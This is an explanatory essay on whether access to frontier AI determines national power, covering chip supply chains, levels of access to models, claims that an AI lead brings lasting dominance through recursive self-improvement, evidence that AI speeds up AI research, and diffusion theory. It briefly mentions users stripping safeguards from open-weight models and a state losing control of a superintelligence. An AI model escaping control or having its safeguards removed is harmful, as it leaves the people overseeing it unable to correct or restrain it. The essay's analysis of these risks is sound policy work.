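# Does access to advanced AI determine national power, and what follows for sharing computing power and models?

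## What national power is, and what it means to have access to AI

Governments increasingly treat advanced artificial intelligence as a source of national power, alongside industry, armed forces and money. A few companies based in the United States and China build the frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most other countries use these models over the internet, while the companies keep them on their own servers. Suppose a country's tax ministry, army and banks all come to run on one such model, and the company's home government can order the company to switch it off. Is that country stronger or weaker than before?

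*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes almost every state outside the United States and China as a consumer of frontier AI through foreign cloud services. Those two countries control about ninety per cent of the computing power that developers use to build and run frontier systems. In June 2026, an American order to one developer temporarily cut off users abroad. Whether relying on foreign AI strengthens or weakens a country depends on how one defines power and on what the country holds when it "has" AI.

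### Resources and outcomes

"National power" has two main senses. It can mean what a state possesses, such as population, factories, warships, and now perhaps data centres, or it can mean what a state can get others to do. The American Interest's *What Is Power* (2009) quotes the political scientist Joseph Nye's definition of the second sense, "the ability to influence the behavior of others to get the outcome one wants". It uses nuclear weapons to show how the two senses differ, since these weapons are incomparably destructive but do little for their owner beyond deterring other nuclear states. Tellis (2015), in *Assessing National Power in Asia*, places a third conception, ability, between resources and outcomes.

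Ability is the most useful of these. National power, in this sense, is a state's ability, relative to other states, to get what it wants from them and to resist what they want from it. *Methods of National Power Analysis* (Kitchen 2026) defends a similar view, distinguishing power from both success and the things that produce power. North Vietnam won the Vietnam War, but few people would conclude that it was more powerful than the United States. To illustrate the second distinction, Kitchen uses a bottle of whiskey, which can make somebody drunk, but only if somebody drinks it, and the effect depends on the drinker and the company. Similarly, a warehouse full of AI chips can give a state power, but only if the chips are used, and the effect depends on who uses them and in what circumstances.

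The definition covers both getting what a country wants and resisting what others want, and in the opening case AI may affect these in opposite ways. A ministry that collects taxes more efficiently and an army that plans faster may give the country more means to pursue its aims abroad. But the country may also find it harder to refuse a demand from the government that can switch the model off. Whether it seems stronger or weaker overall will depend on which effect is counted.

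Power is also relative, because it exists only between particular states. If two rivals adopt the same foreign model at the same time and use it equally well, neither gains on the other, though both may gain on a neighbour that did not adopt it, and both now depend on the supplier. Kitchen adds that the relevant comparison varies from one contest to another, which matters a good deal for AI. It may be a state's rank, its distance from a rival, or its distance from the leader, and in some fields the leader takes a disproportionate share of the benefit. A state that is a year behind the best model in the world could be at a serious disadvantage against an adversary that has that model, but not against one that is two years behind.

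States usually exercise power through economic, military, technological and diplomatic channels, and AI could plausibly work through all of them. Firms might produce more with the same workforce, and an army might sift intelligence faster. A country might control a technology that others cannot make, or trade access to it for political concessions. But strength in one channel converts poorly into strength in another, and Kitchen argues that no common unit exists for adding them up. National totals therefore rest on arbitrary weights. When Nigeria's statisticians updated the basis of their GDP figures in 2014, the country's measured GDP nearly doubled, but no serious scholar concluded that its power had nearly doubled too.

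In *The Power of Nations*, Beckley objects to such totals for a different reason. Gross measures count a country's assets and ignore its liabilities, so Beckley proposes subtracting the liabilities. The proposal concerns national resources in general, but it suits a rented AI model fairly well. The service is an asset while it runs, but the harm from losing it at a bad moment is a liability, which a count of how many ministries use AI would leave out.

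### Training a model and running it

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple, connected processing units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, developers feed the network enormous quantities of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce errors in the output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) estimates that the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A later stage, which uses less computing power, refines the model for particular uses. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

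Training produces a set of files full of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model, with or without the developer's permission. Running the model, which engineers call inference, takes far less computing power than training it, but every answer takes some, and models that work through a problem in many steps before answering take more. The computing power for both, known as compute, comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. A country that gets the weights for free therefore still needs chips and electricity for as long as it wants to use the model.

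Distillation is a cheaper way to acquire some of a model's abilities. A developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The developer does not need the teacher's weights, so keeping them secret is not a complete defence. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. Because distillation requires an existing teacher, it helps followers catch up but cannot by itself advance the frontier.

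### The supply chain

Every model depends on a long industrial chain, and different countries dominate different parts of it. The table's physical steps come mainly from Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, and its entries for data centres and models come from Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*.

| Step | What happens there | Main country |
|---|---|---|
| Minerals | Companies mine and refine the rare earths that go into electronics | China |
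| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD and others design the AI chips | United States |
| Lithography | ASML builds the machines that print circuits onto silicon | Netherlands |
| Fabrication | TSMC, and to a much smaller extent Samsung, manufacture the chips | Taiwan, then South Korea |
| Data centre | Operators house, power and cool the chips | United States, then China |
| Model | Developers train the weights | United States, then China |
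| Application | Firms and public bodies build products on top of a model | No single country |

Several of these steps are chokepoints, meaning that the few actors who control them can deny them to everyone else. Control of a step can also be shared between countries, which the table doesn't show. ASML's machines contain critical American components, and Späth describes how Washington used this to press the Dutch government into refusing export licences for China. (An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled good, technology or service to foreigners.) A step located in the Netherlands is therefore partly under American control. Späth considers China's hold on rare-earth refining more secure than the Dutch position, because the Dutch depend on the United States for parts and for their security, while Beijing is under no comparable constraint.

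A country also needs more than the supply chain that runs from mines to applications. *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli, 2026) uses eight layers, including energy, internet connectivity, education and research, and cybersecurity. Foreign governments have much less influence over most of these, and domestic neglect is the more likely problem. A foreign supplier cannot make up for a ministry where nobody knows how to use the technology.

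### A ladder of access

"Having AI" can mean very different arrangements, which can be ranked from the most foreign control to the least. They differ in what a foreign government could still take away and how soon the loss would do harm.

The lowest level of access is hosted access, in which the model stays on its owner's servers and the user sends requests and receives answers. The user may do this through an app, software that sends requests automatically, or a service that allows some customisation, but the owner always keeps the weights. A foreign government can cut off the whole service by ordering the owner to withdraw it. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that this can happen within days, usually without any remedy under the customer's contract, and that the government can then restore access to some customers and not others. Drawing on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham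 Newman, they add that a state at the hub of a network can monitor traffic as well as stop it, so the government may also be able to monitor the service. Segal suggests that technology companies could themselves cut off weaker countries in a dispute over tax or regulation.

At the next level of access, the developer licenses a model to run in a data centre inside the customer's country. If the customer controls the building and the machines, and the software can run without contacting the developer, the model can keep working after the licence ends. A foreign government could still block new versions, repairs, technical support and replacement chips, or prevent the arrangement from starting. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that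 May, but the legal authority for it remains.

A country gains little control over AI merely by having data centres within its borders. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, distinguish storing data inside a country from controlling the systems that process it, since a foreign company can operate a local data centre. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group whose index Woodward and Rogoyski cite, concluded that national data centres mostly shift a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another.

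An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. If a country runs such a model on its own chips, nobody can recall the weights, even if hosting sites delete their copies. A foreign government can still withhold the next model and the next delivery of chips. Beijing could stop Chinese companies from releasing future weights, and in July 2026 there were reports that Washington was considering restrictions on access to Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that governments should keep lawful copies of the weights and the capacity to run them, rather than count on a download site staying open. They estimate that this domestic capacity would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, plus a few million to adapt a model to a national language.

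This rung has drawbacks unrelated to foreign governments. The operator has to find and fix the model's faults, whereas the owner of a hosted model can repair every user's version at once. Users can also strip out an open-weight model's safeguards. Singh and Sengupta point out that a model under national control when it is installed may later come to depend on foreign updates and connected foreign services.

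A country that trains its own models does not have to wait for others to release theirs, but it still depends on foreign chips. If its developers rely on distillation, a foreign company can also try to block their access to the teacher model. Training is also far more expensive. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a projection that by 2027 a single training run for a large frontier model will cost over a billion dollars. But better algorithms alone halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance roughly every eight months, so a determined state can build a model as good as last year's. Because power is relative, whether that is good enough depends on what its rivals are using.

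On the top rung, a country would design and manufacture its own chips, though a foreign government could still deny it lithography machines, spare parts or refined minerals. No country has fully reached this rung. The United States relies on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines, and China has struggled to replace foreign chipmaking equipment. Complete self-sufficiency is therefore a poor test of "sovereign AI". The phrase is best reserved for AI that a state can run, direct or build without another state's permission, with the degree of independence stated, because otherwise it could mean anything from a rented server to a national chip industry.

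The ladder ranks control, and control is not the same as power. A country on the bottom rung may be using the best model in the world, while one that trains its own makes do with something worse. How far up should a government climb, then? Singh and Sengupta treat this as a planning problem. They let O stand for openness to foreign technology, from 0 (isolation) to 1 (full integration). The benefits of openness, g ln(1 + kO), grow ever more slowly, and the cost of exposure, pO, grows in a straight line. With α for the weight a government puts on sovereignty and λ for its sensitivity to risk, the best level is where one more unit of openness brings as much benefit as harm:

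O = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k

A government that cares more about sovereignty, or would suffer more harm from exposure, should open up less. This is sensible, though nobody can observe p, and the more worrying assumption is that harm rises in a straight line with exposure. If a ministry, an army and the banks all relied on the same foreign model, they could fail together, and the harm might be much more than three times that of one ministry failing alone. Singh and Sengupta allow that harm could rise faster than in a straight line, and in that case a government has reason to spread its dependence across different models even if it cannot reduce it.

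### Three claims

Arguments about AI and national power tend to run together three claims that call for different evidence.

One claim is that the country that leads in AI gains lasting power. For this to be true, the lead has to persist, and the leader has to be able to turn it into influence over others. Segal raises the possibility that followers will never catch up if building models continues to require huge amounts of energy, chips and capital, and if advanced models help to build better ones, but notes that some researchers are sceptical. Späth thinks the contest is winner-take-all for the United States and China, but that other countries can get strategically sufficient AI without building frontier models.

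Another claim is that a country is less powerful without AI. This could be true even if no country leading in AI ever gains a lasting advantage, just as a country without electricity would be weak whoever had the best power stations. The claim depends heavily on what "without" means. A country that loses access to the best hosted model but can run a good open-weight one loses only the difference in capability between them, which may be large for cyber defence and trivial for sorting tax returns.

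The remaining claim is that using another country's AI gives that country leverage, the ability to influence a state by threatening to withhold something whose loss would hurt it. Leverage depends on how easily the state could find a replacement and how much the supplier would lose by carrying out the threat. American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, as Woodward and Rogoyski observe, so they have a reason to keep the service running, although their government can overrule them.

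The claims about going without and about leverage are closely connected. The more harm the ministry, the army and the banks would suffer from losing the foreign model, the stronger a threat to switch it off becomes. That harm depends on how much they gain from the model and how hard it is to replace.

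## The argument that leading in AI brings lasting power

The claim that the leading country in AI gains lasting power rests on four premises. The first is that AI can do the work of skilled people. The second is that this work includes AI research, so the leader can use its models to build better ones and pull further ahead. The third is that the leader can turn better models into economic output, weapons and the ability to attack other states' computers. The fourth is that followers cannot catch up before the advantage becomes permanent. Someone who accepts only the first premise may still think AI matters enormously, but has little reason to think a lead of a few months could settle who is powerful for decades.

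### Who holds which version

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out all four premises, starting with labour. A state's influence used to rest on its wealth and population. If AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) can rival a skilled workforce, a state can acquire labour by buying chips. Its power then depends on how capable its models are and how many chips it has to run them on.

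To support the research premise, "Superintelligence Strategy" describes a hypothetical AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Running 10,000 copies would, on paper, equal a million researchers. The paper assumes that overall progress speeds up only tenfold, which would still fit a decade of AI development into a year. It calls this process, in which AI does all the research without people, an "intelligence recursion", as distinct from today's practice of AI helping human researchers. The process could end in superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

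Superintelligence would speed up military invention too. A state with what Hendrycks and colleagues call "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals while leaving nuclear deterrence intact, for instance with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also defeat its rivals' nuclear forces, which would leave those rivals at its mercy. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state that alone had superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs, and think its advantage might last for years or indefinitely.

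The idea predates current AI models. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a superiority in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. He thought that whether the leader gained one would depend on how long AI took to go from roughly human to far superhuman ability, compared with the gap between competitors. If this takes weeks and the nearest competitor is six months behind, the leader gets there alone, but if it takes several decades, there will probably be several leading powers.

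Later writers said which countries should lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's military superiority over Iraq in 1991, and that the United States therefore had to win. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a coalition of democracies should get ahead by securing its supply chain and denying chips to its adversaries. It could then attract more members by offering them the benefits of AI.

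Segal, at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that whether leading in AI brings lasting power depends on how the technology develops. Many leaders of AI companies expect models to keep improving predictably with more data and computing power. If they are right, superintelligence could arrive within three to five years and transform geopolitics. Segal does not assume they are, and forecasts vary widely. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that successfully building superintelligence could bring a monopoly of power, but they advise against trying because they expect rivals to sabotage the attempt.

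### The arithmetic of a lead

People usually state a lead in AI in months, but what a month is worth depends on how fast models are improving. Suppose that capability doubles every D months and that a rival trails by L months. The leader has then made L/D doublings that the rival has not, and is ahead by a factor of

2^(L/D)

If a rival is seven months behind the leader and capability doubles every seven months, the leader's models are twice as capable as the rival's. If the doubling time falls to 3.5 months and the lag stays at seven, they are four times as capable, so the gap widens even though the rival has not slowed down. The numbers in this table are illustrative.

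| Rival's lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 1.75 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 14 months | 4 | 16 | 256 |

The doubling times of 7 and 3.5 months match real estimates. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR originally estimated that this length doubled every seven months, but among models released in 2024 and 2025 it doubled about every 3.5 months. The seven-month lag is just a convenient number, and estimates of the real lag depend on the test.

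So far both sides are improving at the same speed. The research premise allows for a worse case, where only the leader speeds up. Suppose the leader starts seven months ahead, with models twice as capable, and halves its doubling time to 3.5 months while the rival's stays at seven. The capability ratio now doubles every seven months. After 14 months the leader's models are eight times as capable as the rival's, and the rival, at its own pace, needs another 21 months to reach the leader's current level.

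### Evidence that AI speeds up AI research

The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

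The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore have to take the 80 per cent largely on trust. But METR's staff do not seem to have been looking for this result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that they had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz adds that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed. A foreign government that could see only those models might well have missed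 the acceleration.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would imply. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. AI assistance speeds up only the algorithms, so for overall progress to double, algorithmic progress has to go perhaps two to three times as fast. But researchers need computing power as well, to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, then

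rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)

Making research two to three times as fast without extra compute requires the labour term to grow by the square of the speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the figure to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelve times.

Because of the square root, a tenfold speed-up in algorithmic progress, of the kind Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, would take a hundredfold increase in labour if experimental compute did not grow. This simple model also implies that a lead in chips helps a country gain a lead in algorithms. A country with equally good AI researchers but a quarter of its rival's chips would make at most half as much algorithmic progress, and less if it also lacked enough chips to run those researchers.

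The acceleration may have a more ordinary cause than AI assistance. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Developers train these models to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models sped up in the same way in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have benefited from the same technique a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds an earlier acceleration when reasoning models arrived, on three of its four measures. METR's reasons for crediting AI assistance are redacted, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. If nostalgebraist is right, the episode is also evidence against the premise that followers cannot catch up, since OpenAI led for about a year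 before a competitor caught up.

OpenAI's own evidence concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results of 13 models on a sample of OpenAI's code. The lines show loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

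This is a striking break, but AI may not have caused it. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with computing power to spare. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that it is, but reports that OpenAI admits the sample is small.

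In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which publishes Anthropic's curve, Kaplan (2026) stresses that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Broader indices of capability do not show the break seen in OpenAI's loss. METR's tentative explanation for this gap is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, as reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

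In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that self-improvement runs by itself. But a company can release models more often without improving them faster, and a remark in an interview is weaker evidence than METR's measurements.

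AI probably now speeds up research at one leading developer at least, though outsiders can't measure by how much. This widens the gap between the United States and China only if American developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google speed up more than Chinese ones. If both sides speed up equally, the lag in months stays the same and only its value rises, as in the table.

### From capability to power

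A model that can complete tasks four times as long does not make an army four times as strong, because much depends on thresholds. If neither of two navies can find the other's submarines, it hardly matters whose model comes closer. But if one navy's model is just good enough to find them and the other's falls just short, that small difference could decide a war. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) compares AI to air power, where a small fleet of fifth-generation aircraft would do well against a larger fleet of second-generation ones. The ratio of two models' capabilities can therefore understate a difference in power as easily as overstate it. In civilian industry the thresholds are less sharp, and a country may gain more by getting an older model into every firm than by having the most advanced one, as the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's theory of diffusion would suggest.

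Physical limits are a more general problem for the argument. In Clancy and Naugle's model, AI needs chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers, and each takes time to expand. Growth is rapid while all of them are plentiful, then slows as the scarcest runs short. For example, a country can't use chips it can't power. A country can delay the slowdown by drawing on foreign supplies, and a rival can hasten it by attacking those supplies, as Iran did when it targeted data centres with drones. The model is qualitative and its curves are hypotheses. But if the leader's growth slows first, and its capability then doubles only every 28 months, it would be only about 1.2 times as capable as a rival seven months behind.

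METR saw no bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year, although Anthropic also redacted the analysis of this. That finding concerns research, not what a state does with the results. If a model designed a working missile shield today, factories would still have to build the interceptors, engineers would have to test them, and the armed forces would have to learn to use them, probably in full view of rival intelligence services. Cyber operations need far less of this, because software can be copied in seconds. The premise about converting an AI lead into power is therefore most credible for cyber operations and least credible for anything that has to be manufactured.

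### Copying and theft

Followers can avoid repeating some of the leader's work by distilling its models, hiring its staff, reading its papers or stealing its weights. Stealing the weights could close a gap of many months in a day. Aschenbrenner warned that poor security at American companies would hand their lead to China, and Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to protect the weights of advanced models. This risk weakens the argument, because a lead is not yet lasting if one successful theft could erase it.

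But if capability doubles every 3.5 months, a thief who steals the leader's model and cannot match its research will fall behind by a factor of two within 3.5 months. The thief also needs enough chips to run the model on a useful scale. Outsiders cannot distill a model they cannot query, and developers do hold back their strongest models. Copying will usually keep a follower close to the leader without putting it ahead. The remaining gap matters little if power grows smoothly with capability, but it could matter a great deal if the leader is about to cross a threshold, such as being able to find submarines.

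### Nuclear weapons and sabotage

A state that can answer any attack with nuclear weapons can refuse many of its opponent's demands, however good the opponent's AI is. To gain a strategic monopoly, the leader in AI would have to remove that ability to retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might do this by exposing submarines, finding mobile missile launchers or making missile defence work. These are possibilities rather than forecasts, and each would be hard to achieve. A defence that stopped 95 per cent of several hundred warheads would still leave many cities in ruins, and the leader could not be sure of stopping that many until it faced a real attack. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the American programme to intercept Soviet missiles failed to produce an impermeable defence despite heavy investment.

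Nuclear deterrence has limits, however. A government can credibly threaten nuclear war over an invasion, but hardly over lost export markets or the gradual theft of its secrets. A leader in AI could gain a good deal of power in these ways without provoking a nuclear response. Most countries also have no nuclear weapons. A middle power without them has to rely on an ally's, and if that ally is the United States, those weapons don't protect it from American pressure.

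Rivals might also stop the leader before it gets that far. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI can expect others to sabotage the project, with anything from covert cyberattacks that degrade a training run to missile strikes on data centres. Rivals would act because they would suffer whether the leader controlled a superintelligence or lost control of it. There is a partial precedent in the early 1960s, when the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme. To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend clear escalation ladders, data centres far from cities, and enough openness for each side to see what the other is doing.

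If mutual deterrence works, no country can turn a lead in AI into a monopoly. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that deterrence could prevent a race, but doubts that it would permanently halt progress rather than slow it, and warns of military escalation. If developers made their projects very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with ballistic missiles, and that situation would be dangerously unstable.

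A rival would also struggle to know when to act. Satellite photos of a data centre don't show how fast the research inside is going. Even after METR had 11 weeks of privileged access to Anthropic, its estimates of the research speed-up ranged from almost nothing to nearly threefold. A foreign intelligence service would probably know less, so the rival might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

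### Companies and governments

Segal doubts the argument's premise that a lead held by American companies is a lead held by the United States. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. The companies understand the technology better than the officials who regulate it, and do not always do what the government wants. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, even though its model Claude was supporting American operations in Iran at the time. Segal thinks the Communist Party is clearly in command in China, setting long-term strategy and directing private companies towards it.

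A government can still compel a company on its own territory, and Washington's order of June 2026 cut off foreign users regardless of the developer's preference. But ordering a company to stop a service is easier than making its researchers build a weapon they object to. An American lead may therefore give Washington a more dependable power to deny AI to others than to use it for its own ends. That is worse for a country that relies on an American model than the reverse would be, because Washington could cut off its access.

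## The argument that spreading AI through the economy matters more than inventing it

Even if American developers keep the best models, another country could benefit more from the technology. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding compares three industrial revolutions and concludes that the country that came out ahead was the one that used new technology across its whole economy, whether or not it had invented that technology.

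### Two theories of how states rise

Scholars of international relations have usually favoured the "leading sector" theory, in which a state rises by dominating a few fast-growing new industries. Its firms enter these industries first and earn monopoly profits, and the state turns that wealth into influence. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024) quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary that great powers became hegemons through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". If this is true of AI, a government should keep the best developers at home and stop their methods from leaking abroad.

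Ding's theory is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which change many industries and take decades to spread. Ding explains in *China's AI Implementation Gap* that such a technology keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere, and brings benefits only once people in each industry have developed other innovations to complement it. In *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy*, a 2024 interview on the podcast The New Bazaar, Ding gives the example of factories that switched from steam to electricity. Owners at first replaced the central steam engine with an electric one but kept the old shafts and belts that carried its power to the machines. This gained them little, but productivity rose once they powered each machine separately and changed the layout of the factory.

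A few brilliant inventors can't adapt a new technology for a whole country, so Ding thinks the most important institutions are the ones that train large numbers of ordinary engineers.

| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the gains arrive | Soon after the invention | Decades later |
| What puts a country ahead | A monopoly on innovation | Faster adoption |
| Where growth comes from | A few new industries | Most of the economy |
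| Which institutions matter | Top research centres | Broad training of engineers |

### Three industrial revolutions

Leading-sector accounts of Britain's rise between about 1780 and 1840 centre on cotton textiles. But the Foundation for American Innovation recounts that productivity and industrial output took off only decades after inventions such as the spinning jenny. If cotton explained Britain's rise, growth should have come sooner. In Schneider's interview *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding instead credits the slow spread of iron machinery through the rest of the economy. French inventors also produced many of the major breakthroughs, but Britain had more people who understood applied mechanics well enough to put the new machines to use.

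Some of them learned it at evening lectures in mechanics' institutes. Ding mentions the institutes in his reply to a set of reviews in the journal *Asia Policy* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*). Most of the institutes opened in the 1820s or later, so they can explain at most the last part of Britain's rise. Drezner's review also mentions trade associations, which connected engineers with scientists and entrepreneurs.

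The United States became the leading economic power during the second industrial revolution, from about 1870 to 1914, overtaking Britain in productivity as well as size. Leading-sector theory would have predicted Germany instead, because German firms dominated advanced chemicals and the best American chemistry students went to Germany for their doctorates. Ding attributes the American lead to interchangeable manufacturing, in which machine tools make parts so uniform that any copy will fit. American firms used the method to make sewing machines, bicycles and many other products. Land-grant universities, endowed with federal land, helped by training practical mechanical engineers all over the country.

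Japan is the most useful case because the expected change of leader did not happen there. By the 1980s Japanese firms led in consumer electronics and important semiconductor components, and the country's productivity had risen from around 30 per cent of the American level to within five or ten per cent of it (Ding's figure for the remaining gap differs between interviews). Leading-sector theory implies that Japan should have pulled ahead, but its catch-up stalled in the 1990s while American firms, including those in services, adopted computers much more widely. Ding blames a shortage of software engineers in Japan. The education ministry set the curriculum centrally and concentrated on a few centres of excellence, and the country admitted few foreign engineers. American universities designed their own computer science courses, and immigrants added to the supply of engineers.

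Because three cases are few, Ding also tested part of the theory statistically on a broader sample of countries. He found that computers spread further in countries that trained software engineers more widely. This supports the link between training and adoption, although rich countries can more easily afford both computers and computer science departments. It does not establish that adoption makes a state powerful. In the interview with The New Bazaar, Ding adds that signs of diffusion, such as the number of books published on a technology, predict long-run productivity growth better than patents or research spending.

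### China's diffusion deficit

Ding (2024), in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, argues that judging China by its capacity to innovate overlooks its weakness at spreading what it invents. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), Ding's summary of this research, compares China with the Soviet Union of the 1960s. By 1970 the Soviet Union spent a larger share of its national product on research than any other country, but its planned economy was bad at getting the results into ordinary firms.

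The evidence on China comes mostly from earlier digital technologies. In 2018, over 85 per cent of American firms used cloud computing, more than double the Chinese share. On an international index of access to and use of digital technology, China ranked 83rd, 67 places below the United States. Ding partly blames the government, whose censorship and rules on where firms may store data make foreign cloud services hard to use. China also had fewer places to train engineers. In 2020 and 2021, 29 Chinese universities had at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 159 American ones.

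That last comparison is weaker than it looks. Ding uses papers at leading conferences to estimate how many universities can train an average AI engineer, but those papers are a sign of research, which Ding warns against relying on. A technical college could train hundreds of competent engineers without publishing such a paper. The general pattern also has exceptions, such as China's adoption of mobile payments and high-speed rail on a huge scale. Slow adoption of cloud computing in 2018 may be weak evidence about AI in 2026.

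In Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025) and an early 2026 interview reposted as *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding still expected a decades-long "diffusion marathon" to decide the winner. China's policy, however, has changed. According to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, the State Council's AI+ programme aims to put AI into manufacturing, healthcare, transport and public administration. Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, describes ambitious adoption goals and vaguer hopes that AI will provide "spiritual comfort and companionship".

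Most Chinese labs also publish their models' weights and charge much less than foreign competitors, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress. Both practices speed up adoption, which helps the developers improve their models. This approach is nearly the opposite of a leading-sector strategy, and it makes sense if Ding's theory is right.

It is hard to tell whether this is working inside China. China had some 515 million users of generative AI by June 2025, which a column in the Taipei Times (2025) says could mean an economic revolution or a craze for chatbots. At about that time, American programmers relied on AI for 29 per cent of new code and Chinese programmers for 12 per cent, according to Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one third of new software code*. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial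 revolution*, point to weak demand, overcapacity and deflation. A firm that can't sell what it already makes has little reason to spend money on making more of it with AI. The deficit was probably real for earlier technologies, but these figures are too limited to show that it will persist.

### Armies that adopt well

Michael Horowitz makes a related argument in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), that whether a military can adopt an innovation depends on how much it costs and how much the organisation has to change to use it. Britain's Royal Navy pioneered the aircraft carrier during the First World War, but afterwards treated it largely as support for battleships. The American and Japanese navies did more to work out how to fight with carriers, and in 1941 Japan used six of them together to attack Pearl Harbor. An established power can find such changes especially hard, because its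 officers have built their careers on the old way of fighting.

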